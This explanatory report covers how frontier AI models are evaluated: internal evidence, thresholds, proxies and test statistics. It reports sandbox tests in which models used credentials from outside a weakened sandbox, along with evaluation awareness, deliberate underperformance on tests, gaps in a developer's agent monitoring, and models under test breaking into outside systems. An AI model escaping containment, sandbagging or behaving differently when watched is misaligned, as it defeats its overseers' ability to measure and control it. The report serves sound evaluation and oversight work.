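# Evaluation standards for frontier AI models when most evidence is internal and few outcomes have been observed

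## Why most evidence about frontier models comes from their developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. In late 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-6 line and Google's Gemini 4. They write software, work on open problems in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company that trains a model, called its developer, usually also tests it.

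Governments and customers want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and whether it might work around its operators' restrictions. An evaluation standard specifies what to test to answer such questions, which result counts as a pass, what to publish and who checks the work. So far the answers rest mainly on internal evidence, meaning evidence that the developer produced and controls. Even a published table of scores is internal evidence if the developer wrote the test, ran it and chose which scores to show.

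### One model from training to release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

Nearly all the evidence from training belongs to the developer, whose staff choose the data and watch how the model changes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies usually disclose little about their training data. Yet choices made during training can determine later test results. According to Mynavi News' Japanese report on the launch, *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026), Anthropic deliberately limited some AI-research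 skills in the successor, version 5.2, to the level of another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider with only a test score could not tell whether the company had limited a skill on purpose or had been unable to improve it further.

Next the company's own staff begin to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed-off computer environments and release to customers. Outsiders may not know at this point that the model exists, but they can read a risk report, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers some unreleased models and the review before internal deployment. Its central argument is a series of numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert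 capabilities, followed by a list of ways the argument could fail. Anthropic redacts parts of the public report.

Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, then inform the release. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with its thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer or a rule requires a stated action. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. Anthropic set both thresholds, chose the tests and drew the conclusion. OpenAI also judges its models against its own thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's determination that its November model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

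Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test models or review the developer's evidence, also played a part. The research organisation METR examined how far Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's rating of that risk as low. Governments sometimes act as evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Frontier Design all tested Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Google also described pre-release testing with the US government when it launched Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

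On release day, the developer publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. The card can also include outside findings. For example, section 2.3.6 of the Anthropic card reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is METR's report on the model.

Developers share more of their test results with some readers than with the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scores developers' safety policies, gave the Anthropic policy then in force 77% for openness about results. The policy promised summaries to the public and also allowed for sharing with government bodies, staff, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It scored 50% for replication because it did not require a third party to repeat the tests. Anthropic has since changed its rules on the governance and review of risk reports.

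Once customers have the model, the developer holds the usage records. Fable 5.2 replaced 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the launch. Help Net Security reports that about 55% fewer requests were blocked with 5.2 than with 5.1, according to a count that only Anthropic could have made.

### Outcomes and what stands in for them

Very little of what Anthropic published about Mythos 5.1 is outcome evidence, meaning observations of harm, or of its absence, in real use. Most of it consists of proxy measures, which are test results that stand in for the outcome that matters. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testers use proxies because trying out a capability for large-scale harm would itself be dangerous. Testers then need evidence and expert advice to show that the proxies are appropriate.

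One of Anthropic's cyber tests has a model look for 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. The concern is that this skill could lead to damaging attacks. For that to happen, it has to carry over to unknown flaws, an attacker has to get access to the model and turn a flaw into a working attack, and defenders have to be too slow to fix the flaw. Defenders can use the same skill. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic's customers that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results when searching for flaws in Firefox.

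Other proxies come closer to the outcome. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people perform a task with and without a model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of how developers test by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a version in which novices attempt a harmless simulation of the core steps of a biological attack. This reduces some of the uncertainty about whether a capable model makes a capable attacker, though participants do not have an attacker's motives or months to work on the task.

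Proxies are also weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, where most tasks had no solution except escape. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement on the same test, but Help Net Security also reports that both 5.2 models more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the fall could reflect better recognition of tests, known as evaluation awareness, but it is impossible to tell how much from the percentages alone.

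Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves after release. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the original models.

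Outcome evidence would help close this gap, but there is hardly any for the gravest risks. Nobody has observed a mass-casualty attack that a frontier model made possible. Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. By contrast, there are many documented cases of scams, fraud and intimate imagery made without consent, although systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. The security incidents of 2026, in which models under test broke into outside systems, added some outcome evidence of a different kind.

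New versions also arrive too quickly for rare outcomes to be observed. Suppose a model's use would cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average. The chance of seeing one in the ten weeks between versions 5.1 and 5.2 would be about 2%, so a clean record over that period would be almost no evidence of safety. The older model may stay on sale and continue to generate records, but by then the decision to be made is about its successor. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month.

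Safeguards also affect which outcomes can be observed. If nobody uses Fable 5.1 to make a pathogen, the reason may be that the model cannot help, that the safeguards blocked attempts, or that nobody tried. Removing the safeguards would be justified in the first case but dangerous in the second. Mythos has looser safeguards but a small, vetted group of users, so its record is not evidence of how the general public would use it either.

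When harm does occur, it is hard to attribute to a model. An attacker may use several models along with ordinary tools, and might have succeeded without any of the models. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, the businesses that deploy the applications, and users. The outcome evidence that does exist is also often internal. Much of what Bengio and colleagues report on criminal and state-linked hackers using AI comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can see the hackers' accounts.

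### Why the evidence stays inside the company

The simplest reason is that leading companies have unreleased models more capable than anything the public can use, and only their staff can test them. Universities also cannot afford to repeat the training to see whether the same behaviour appears. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Commercial secrecy is another reason most evidence comes from developers. They compete on training data and methods, and have legitimate reasons to protect them. But the same secrecy can hide bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed data, and outside readers cannot tell whether an omission protects a legitimate interest or hides bad practice.

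Publishing some details of an evaluation would help attackers. A full account of a biological test might include the steps the model got right, and a full account of a safeguard might reveal its gaps. According to UK AISI, careful risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. This is one argument for state-backed evaluators, who can work with such information, although ordinary readers still get only a summary.

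Release schedules also limit outside testing. UK AISI described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with manual work take one to two weeks. The deepest tests use expert attack teams and sometimes include uplift studies, and they take several weeks. An outside group that gets a model shortly before launch may have time only for the lighter tests, and a company that delays launch for the deepest ones risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait.

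Speed also leads developers to reuse evidence from one model for the next. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and equalled or beat it on many tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argued, partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1, that the new model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below the threshold. This is a reasonable way to save work, and the Frontier Model Forum lists comparison with earlier models among the common methods. However, a mistake about Mythos 5.1 could carry over to Opus 5.5.

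Internal evidence is still useful. Developers can watch a model during training, read transcripts of its use by staff and study its inner workings, while an outsider with a few days' access through an ordinary interface can do little of that. Drug makers, audited companies and chemical manufacturers also supply much of the evidence about their own products or accounts. The problem is that developers have an interest in what the evidence shows, and others have few ways to check it.

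### Four things that people call a standard

People who call for "standards" in AI testing can mean four different things. All four apply to Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold for novel weapons.

Rules for running tests would govern how Anthropic obtained its results. They would cover elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum describes such practices, including prompting all the models in a comparison the same way, checking that test questions have not leaked into the training data, and finding out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

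Reporting rules would govern what Anthropic has to tell its readers, such as how many attempts the model had, which tests it did well on, and the basis for the phrase "some uncertainty". The system card is a reporting custom, but developers follow it unevenly, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026).

Rules for grading evidence would rate how far the reported results support the claim. A multiple-choice test and a large uplift study might both favour Anthropic, but they should not count equally. There is no settled method for grading such evidence in frontier AI.

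Rules for auditing the developer would let someone examine the records behind the card and question the people who produced it. Frontier AI has little of this kind of auditing either. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their safety policies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces. In March 2026 METR made the first assessment from inside a developer, examining the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That pilot was limited, but it suggests that a developer can miss problems in its own systems too.

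A company can satisfy one set of rules and fail another. It can report a badly designed test fully and honestly, and an auditor can confirm that the test took place as described without checking whether the result supports the claim. Existing formal standards do not solve this problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific risk-management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, predate frontier models and address systems built for narrow tasks.

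### The evidence dilemma

Decisions about frontier models cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed in the meantime.

Developers face a similar choice. In 2025 several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. They were acting on weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests. With version 5.2 the blocks fell by more than half, and Anthropic says, again based on internal evidence, that the protection is as robust as before. If so, ten weeks of work partly offset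 the disadvantage of acting early.

Waiting may not bring better evidence about frontier models, although the dilemma as usually stated assumes that it will. Evidence about one model accumulates while its successor is already on sale, and much of that evidence never leaves the company. More useful evidence depends on someone deciding to produce and share it. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers, urges policymakers to set up "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for developers. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, though Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge.

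The choice between acting now and waiting for better evidence is harder for some risks than for others. A regulator who waits a year for better figures on AI-assisted fraud accepts a year of losses but can then adjust policy using solid data. With an engineered pandemic, the first clear outcome would be the pandemic itself, so regulators trying to prevent one have to rely on proxy measures, most of which currently come from developers.

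## Setting the claim and the pass mark before testing

A proxy measure can support a decision only if someone has worked out what it stands for and which score would change the decision. Developers do part of this work in their safety frameworks, published policies that set thresholds and the precautions that go with them. Testers do the rest when they turn a threshold into a test with a pass mark.

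### From a threat to a pass mark

The first step is a threat model, an account of who could use a model to cause harm, how they would do it, and what stops them today. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI most closely tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No test can measure that, so OpenAI asks which capabilities a model would need for such harm to happen. For biological weapons, its testers measure how well a model answers questions about five stages of making and releasing a weapon, and whether it can use tools such as online ordering. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have the dangerous capability. An internal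 group of company leaders then reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests.

An invented example with made-up figures illustrates the steps. A developer fears that an extortion group without skilled hackers could use its model to shut down a regional water company. It writes a claim that a test could refute: with tools that such a group can buy, the model cannot carry an attack from the office network through to the pump controls. "The model is safe in cybersecurity" would be too vague, because nobody could say which result would refute it. Experts tell the developer that the attack needs about five moves in a row, each from one protected machine to the next. The capability to test is making one such move, and the indicator is the share of single moves that the model completes on the first try in simulated networks.

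Before testing, the developer names a rule-out result, which would show that the model has not crossed the threshold, and a rule-in result, which would show that it has. The rule-out result is a success rate below 30% per move. At 30%, the chance of five successful moves in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. The rule-in result is a complete attack in at least 3 of 20 runs on a full-scale replica of the network. After a rule-out result, the developer releases the model with ordinary monitoring. After a rule-in result, it adds safeguards against such attacks before release. Any other result leaves the question open, and the developer commits to more testing before it decides. Under STREAM, a reporting standard covered later, developers state what would have falsified their conclusion.

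The example uses two tests because the attack requires each individual move, but a model that can make individual moves may still be unable to plan a whole attack. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous task without the skill being tested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated policy written to meet Californian and European rules, says that some tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a good score on them does not establish that it has. The Frontier Model Forum calls a test of one necessary skill a "bottleneck assessment" and a run through much of the attack a "threat simulation".

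The difficulty of the tasks matters too. A biology quiz can no longer rule anything out if every recent model scores 95% on it. If a simulation is so hard that skilled attackers would fail it, a model's failure doesn't show that it is less capable than they are.

OpenAI publicly reported a case in the undecided zone in 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the highest cyber threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI treats a model as over the threshold when it cannot rule this out. The company ran more tests and concluded 25 days later that Astra did meet the threshold.

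### Which thresholds can be measured as written

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A model at High needs strong security, and in biology and cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting them in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July.

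| Threshold | Substance | Measurable as written? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Partly. Uplift studies measure help, but "meaningful" has no number |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model with equipment makes a threat unaided | No. Safe tests reach only parts of it |
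| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the finding and exploiting of relevant flaws | Largely, once testers agree on a list of targets |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Working attacks through unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks from a high-level goal, without human help | Partly. An attack works or fails, but "many" has no number |
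| OpenAI High, self-improvement | As useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | No. Nobody can observe the comparison directly |
| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | The speed only, and only afterwards |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Meaningful help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Partly, as for OpenAI's High |
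| Anthropic CB-2 | Help with novel weapons that would otherwise need rare experts | No. It rests on expert judgement |
| Anthropic, AI research | A sustained doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Only with an agreed measure of progress |

OpenAI and Anthropic have set almost the same threshold for known weapons. Suppose that in an uplift study 10% of novices complete a harmless simulation without the model and 20% with it. Under OpenAI's text, it is unclear whether that counts as meaningful help. But the text sets a strict baseline, the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI cannot discount its model's help because other chatbots already offer the same. The thresholds for novel weapons differ a little more. OpenAI asks what an expert could do with the model, while Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended on whether the model could replace the experts.

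Whether a model meets the Critical level for cybersecurity depends on how one reads the definition, even though this level looks easier to test. The framework requires working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". When OpenAI placed Astra at this level, its *Path to Astra* paraphrased the condition as finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which would still allow a person to guide some of the steps. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists the company's figures: 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These are large numbers for two well-defended pieces of software, but a reader cannot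 tell from them how many systems count as "many", or how much the researchers who used the model contributed.

The required action was vague as well. A critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that the framework contained almost nothing about the tests and that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected at the time to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

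The thresholds for AI research are numerical speed-ups, which need a baseline. OpenAI compares the time for one generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, with the time it took in 2024. It calls the speed-up a lagging indicator, since nobody can confirm several months of faster progress until they are over. Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling and OpenAI at a fivefold speed-up, so a company could cross Anthropic's well before OpenAI's. Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear.

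Even then, the threshold allowed two answers. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met it. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A threshold that allows both needs to specify which one triggers the action.

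OpenAI has since proposed setting capability thresholds partly by perplexity, which avoids vague adjectives. It wants all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each successive threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The measure is exact but only distantly related to any particular harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity values, which come from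 its internal code.

### How many tasks it takes to clear a mark

Suppose the invented developer's model completes 24 of 100 single moves. That is below the 30% mark, but another 100 moves of the same kind might have given 19 or 29 successes. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

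One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every possible true rate *p* that is close enough to the observed score *f* from *n* tasks:

|*f* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard deviation of the score, its typical variation by chance, when the true rate is *p*. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. For a true rate of 30% and 100 tasks, the right-hand side comes to 9 percentage points. The observed 24% is only 6 points away, so 30% is inside the interval, which runs from about 17% to 33%, and the model has not met the pass mark.

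Now suppose the model completes 96 of 400 moves. The score is still 24%, but the permitted distance from 30% shrinks to 4.5 points. The score is 6 points away, so 30% is ruled out. The interval runs from about 20% to 28%, and the model clears the mark. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the variation due to chance. The extra 300 tasks have to be new, because repeating the first 100 would mostly show how consistent the model is on those.

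The interval accounts only for sampling error. Poor elicitation would lower the score without widening the interval, and OpenAI regards any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. A developer that expects better prompting to add five points could require the whole interval to lie below 25%, in which case even 96 out of 400 would not pass.

### Unequal errors and late marks

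The rule that the whole interval must lie below 30% guards more against false clearance (passing a dangerous model) than against false alarms (holding back a harmless one). A model whose true rate is exactly 30% passes the 100-task test a little under 3% of the time. But passing requires a score of 21 or less, and a model whose true rate is 24% achieves that only about 28% of the time. With 400 tasks, that model passes about 78% of the time, and the risk of false clearance stays below 3%. So a developer that wants fewer false alarms can add tasks and keep the 30% mark.

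The acceptable risk depends on how harmful a false clearance would be compared with a false alarm. If a false clearance is 19 times as harmful, clearing a model is the better choice only when the probability that it is dangerous is below 1 in 20. A confidence interval does not give that probability, which also depends on other evidence about the model. A developer that treats the two errors alike is assuming they are equally harmful, which is hard to defend when a false clearance could lead to a mass-casualty attack.

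This arithmetic holds only if the developer sets the pass mark before seeing the score. A developer that has already seen an interval of 20% to 28% could set the mark at 30% and announce a pass. If the interval had been 25% to 33%, it might have chosen 35%. Choosing which tests to report after seeing the results causes a similar problem. If each of ten independent tests has a 3% chance of clearing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one clears it is about 26%, and the developer could report only that test.

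Medical researchers guard against this by registering a trial's main outcome before they enrol patients. Developers may be unable to publish a pass mark that would reveal a sensitive test, but they could give a dated copy to an outside evaluator. OpenAI describes its indicative thresholds as predetermined, but outsiders cannot check this without such a copy.

### Two proposals from 2024

In 2024, when only four companies had published safety frameworks, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed seven criteria for judging them, with 21 indicators in total. The criteria fall into three groups: whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. For the credibility criterion, graders look for a clear causal path from the framework's rules to lower risk, evidence for that path, and agreement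 among experts. For robustness, they look at safety margins, overlapping methods, stress tests and revisions. Each criterion gets a grade from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Outside researchers can grade by survey or in a Delphi study, where they discuss their grades and then revise them. Auditors can grade with access to confidential material.

The rubric has acknowledged weaknesses. Many criteria require personal judgement, neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart, and all seven criteria count equally although some surely matter more. It also covers a company's policy, not its test results. The invented developer might earn an A for explaining its 30% pass mark, but its result of 24 out of 100 would still be inconclusive.

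Others have continued this kind of grading, as in the 2025 study that scored Anthropic's policy in percentages. The rubric's creators expected that regulators might one day have to assess frameworks, and OpenAI now uses its governance framework to meet requirements in California's frontier AI act and the European Union's code of practice.

In the second proposal, Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. They listed three assumptions about existing models: that testers have considered every route to harm, that the proxy tasks are good measures, and that elicitation has brought out the model's abilities. Seven more concern forecasts about future models, for example that warning signs will appear early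 enough for the developer to stop. They thought developers might be able to justify some of the assumptions where the danger is human misuse, but saw no way at present to do so for models acting on their own, which may find routes to harm that no human has thought of.

Developers have adopted part of the idea. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ways its argument could fail. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold. This is less than Barnett and Thiergart asked for, because OpenAI does not commit to publishing this documentation, and because the decision to stop a release depends on the level of remaining risk rather than the strength of the justification.

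The invented developer made an assumption of this kind, that the attacker gets one try at each move, when it calculated that five moves at 30% each would succeed about once in 400 attacks. If failed moves go unnoticed and the attacker can make five independent tries at each, the chance of completing a move rises from 30% to 83%, and the chance of completing all five rises to about 40%. The model's score and its confidence interval would be the same in both cases.

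## Running internal tests whose results can be trusted

The hypothetical developer's model completed 24 of 100 moves. That score depends partly on chance and partly on the developer's choices about which simulated networks to use, which tools to supply, how many attempts to allow and how to grade them.

Two guides from 2026 give advice on these choices. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May. In July, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both guides address third-party evaluators, but a developer that tests its own model has to make the same choices.

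The guides cover different kinds of test. The International Network deals with automated tests, mostly sets of questions whose answers software can grade. It leaves out tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps), attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Agents are next on its list, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). OpenAI writes mainly about agents and safeguards, and says little about statistics, human baselines or automated graders. The company has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but its main request is that they push the models harder, which makes the models look more dangerous.

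### Whether the tasks represent the capability

A test has construct validity to the extent that its score is evidence of the capability the tester claims to measure. The hypothetical developer wants to know whether its model can move between protected machines. If the simulated networks come from public training exercises, the model may have seen the solutions, in which case a high score would partly reflect memory. If the networks have no staff responding to alarms, the score may exaggerate what the model could do against a real water company.

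Many published benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) offer little evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) used a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
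| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered concepts that experts define differently, such as "harmlessness". Borrowed tasks also cause problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

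The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and omits tests that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not hold for developers' own danger tests. The percentages are also approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The International Network advises testers to record whether a benchmark measures the capability directly, is only related to it, or predicts a later outcome. It also warns that testers who insist on automatic grading may measure whatever software can easily score.

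### How hard the tester pushes the model

OpenAI uses the word "harness" for the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model. A harness that saves the state of a task and retries failed steps may let a model finish work it never finishes in a simpler one. In OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the earlier steps of a long task and kept the relevant details available.

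A model's score also depends on its budget of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. When UK AISI raised the budget in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that testers should describe such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the most the model can do.

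The right amount of elicitation depends on the claim. To compare two models, testers use the same setup for both. To find out what a model can do, they use the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly have. The invented developer's claim is about an extortion group, so the developer should give the model the tools and budget that such a group could afford.

Tuning can also introduce error, because testers who adjust their prompts until the score stops rising may end up with prompts that suit only those tasks. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the tasks three ways: two to five for exploration, typically 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% that the testers don't look at until the final run. Writing enough tasks could be expensive. The invented developer needs about 400 tasks in its final run to clear the 30% mark with a score of 24%, so at these proportions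 it would have to write between 1,300 and 2,000 in total. The network adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage, so a large test can use a smaller tuning share.

The network calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In a danger test, though, it is usually less harmful than giving up on tuning too early. Tuning on the final tasks makes the model look more capable than it is, which may cause a false alarm, while giving up too early may lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model.

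### Repeated runs and related tasks

A model can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. This happens even when testers set the model's randomness to zero, partly because of how the provider's servers batch requests. The International Network recommends running each task several times.

Two models can score about the same on a single run even though one is more useful to an attacker who can retry. Suppose model A always completes the same 24 of 100 moves and never completes the rest, while model B has a 24% chance at every move. Both score about 24% on a single run. With five tries at each move, model A still completes 24, but model B completes about 75, because its chance of at least one success on each move is 1 − 0.76⁵. If attackers can retry unnoticed, the share of moves completed at least once is a better measure of the risk than the average success rate.

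The cost of each attempt matters too, and OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs $20, a model that succeeds only once in 50 attempts still gives an attacker a success for about $1,000.

Repeated runs do not add independent tasks, and closely related tasks add fewer than their number suggests. Suppose the developer's 400 moves come from 40 simulated networks with ten moves each. A model that copes well with one network will tend to succeed at many of its ten moves. Statisticians allow for this with a quantity called the design effect:

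design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same group. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of unrelated tasks that would be equally informative. If *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 400 moves are as informative as about 108 unrelated ones. The permitted distance from a true rate of 30% then grows from 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points, so a score of 24% now falls within it. If the model always succeeded or failed at all ten moves in a group together, *ρ* would be 1 and the 400 moves would be only as informative as 40 unrelated ones.

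Neither guide explains this correction. The International Network recommends varied tasks and a power analysis, which estimates how many tasks a test needs. That estimate will be too low if the tester treats related tasks as independent.

### Human baselines and automated graders

A success rate of 24% could be higher than most people would achieve. To interpret it, the invented developer needs baselines, which are the scores of comparison groups on the same tasks. The first group would be people with roughly the skills of an extortion group, working without the model. Comparing their score with the 24% would show whether the model adds anything. The second group would be professional security testers, whose results would show whether anyone can complete the moves with the tools provided.

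Experts are expensive, so human comparison groups tend to be small. If 4 of 10 professionals complete a task, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 17% to 69%. A developer could not tell from this whether a model that succeeds half the time is better or worse than a professional. Participants also need enough time and a reason to try hard, or the comparison will make the model look better than it is.

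Grading is simple when a program can check whether the model reached the next machine. Grading a written plan for a laboratory procedure requires judgement, which testers often leave to another language model. The International Network recommends checking this grader against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. It also suggests using several graders, or a statistical method that corrects the automated grades with a smaller set of human ones.

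A grader can agree with human experts on most tasks and still put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30% and a model succeeds at 32% of tasks. If the grader misses a quarter of the successes but makes no other mistakes, it agrees with the experts on 92% of tasks, but the reported score is 24%. Adding tasks would make that score more precise without correcting the error. Testers should therefore report separately how many successes the grader misses and how many failures it accepts.

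### When a low score counts as inability

A test gives a lower bound on a model's capability, because the model might have succeeded at some of the tasks it failed if it had been given better prompts, different tools or a larger budget. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine and the tester has allowed for chance. A model that has memorised the answers, for example, can score above its real ability.

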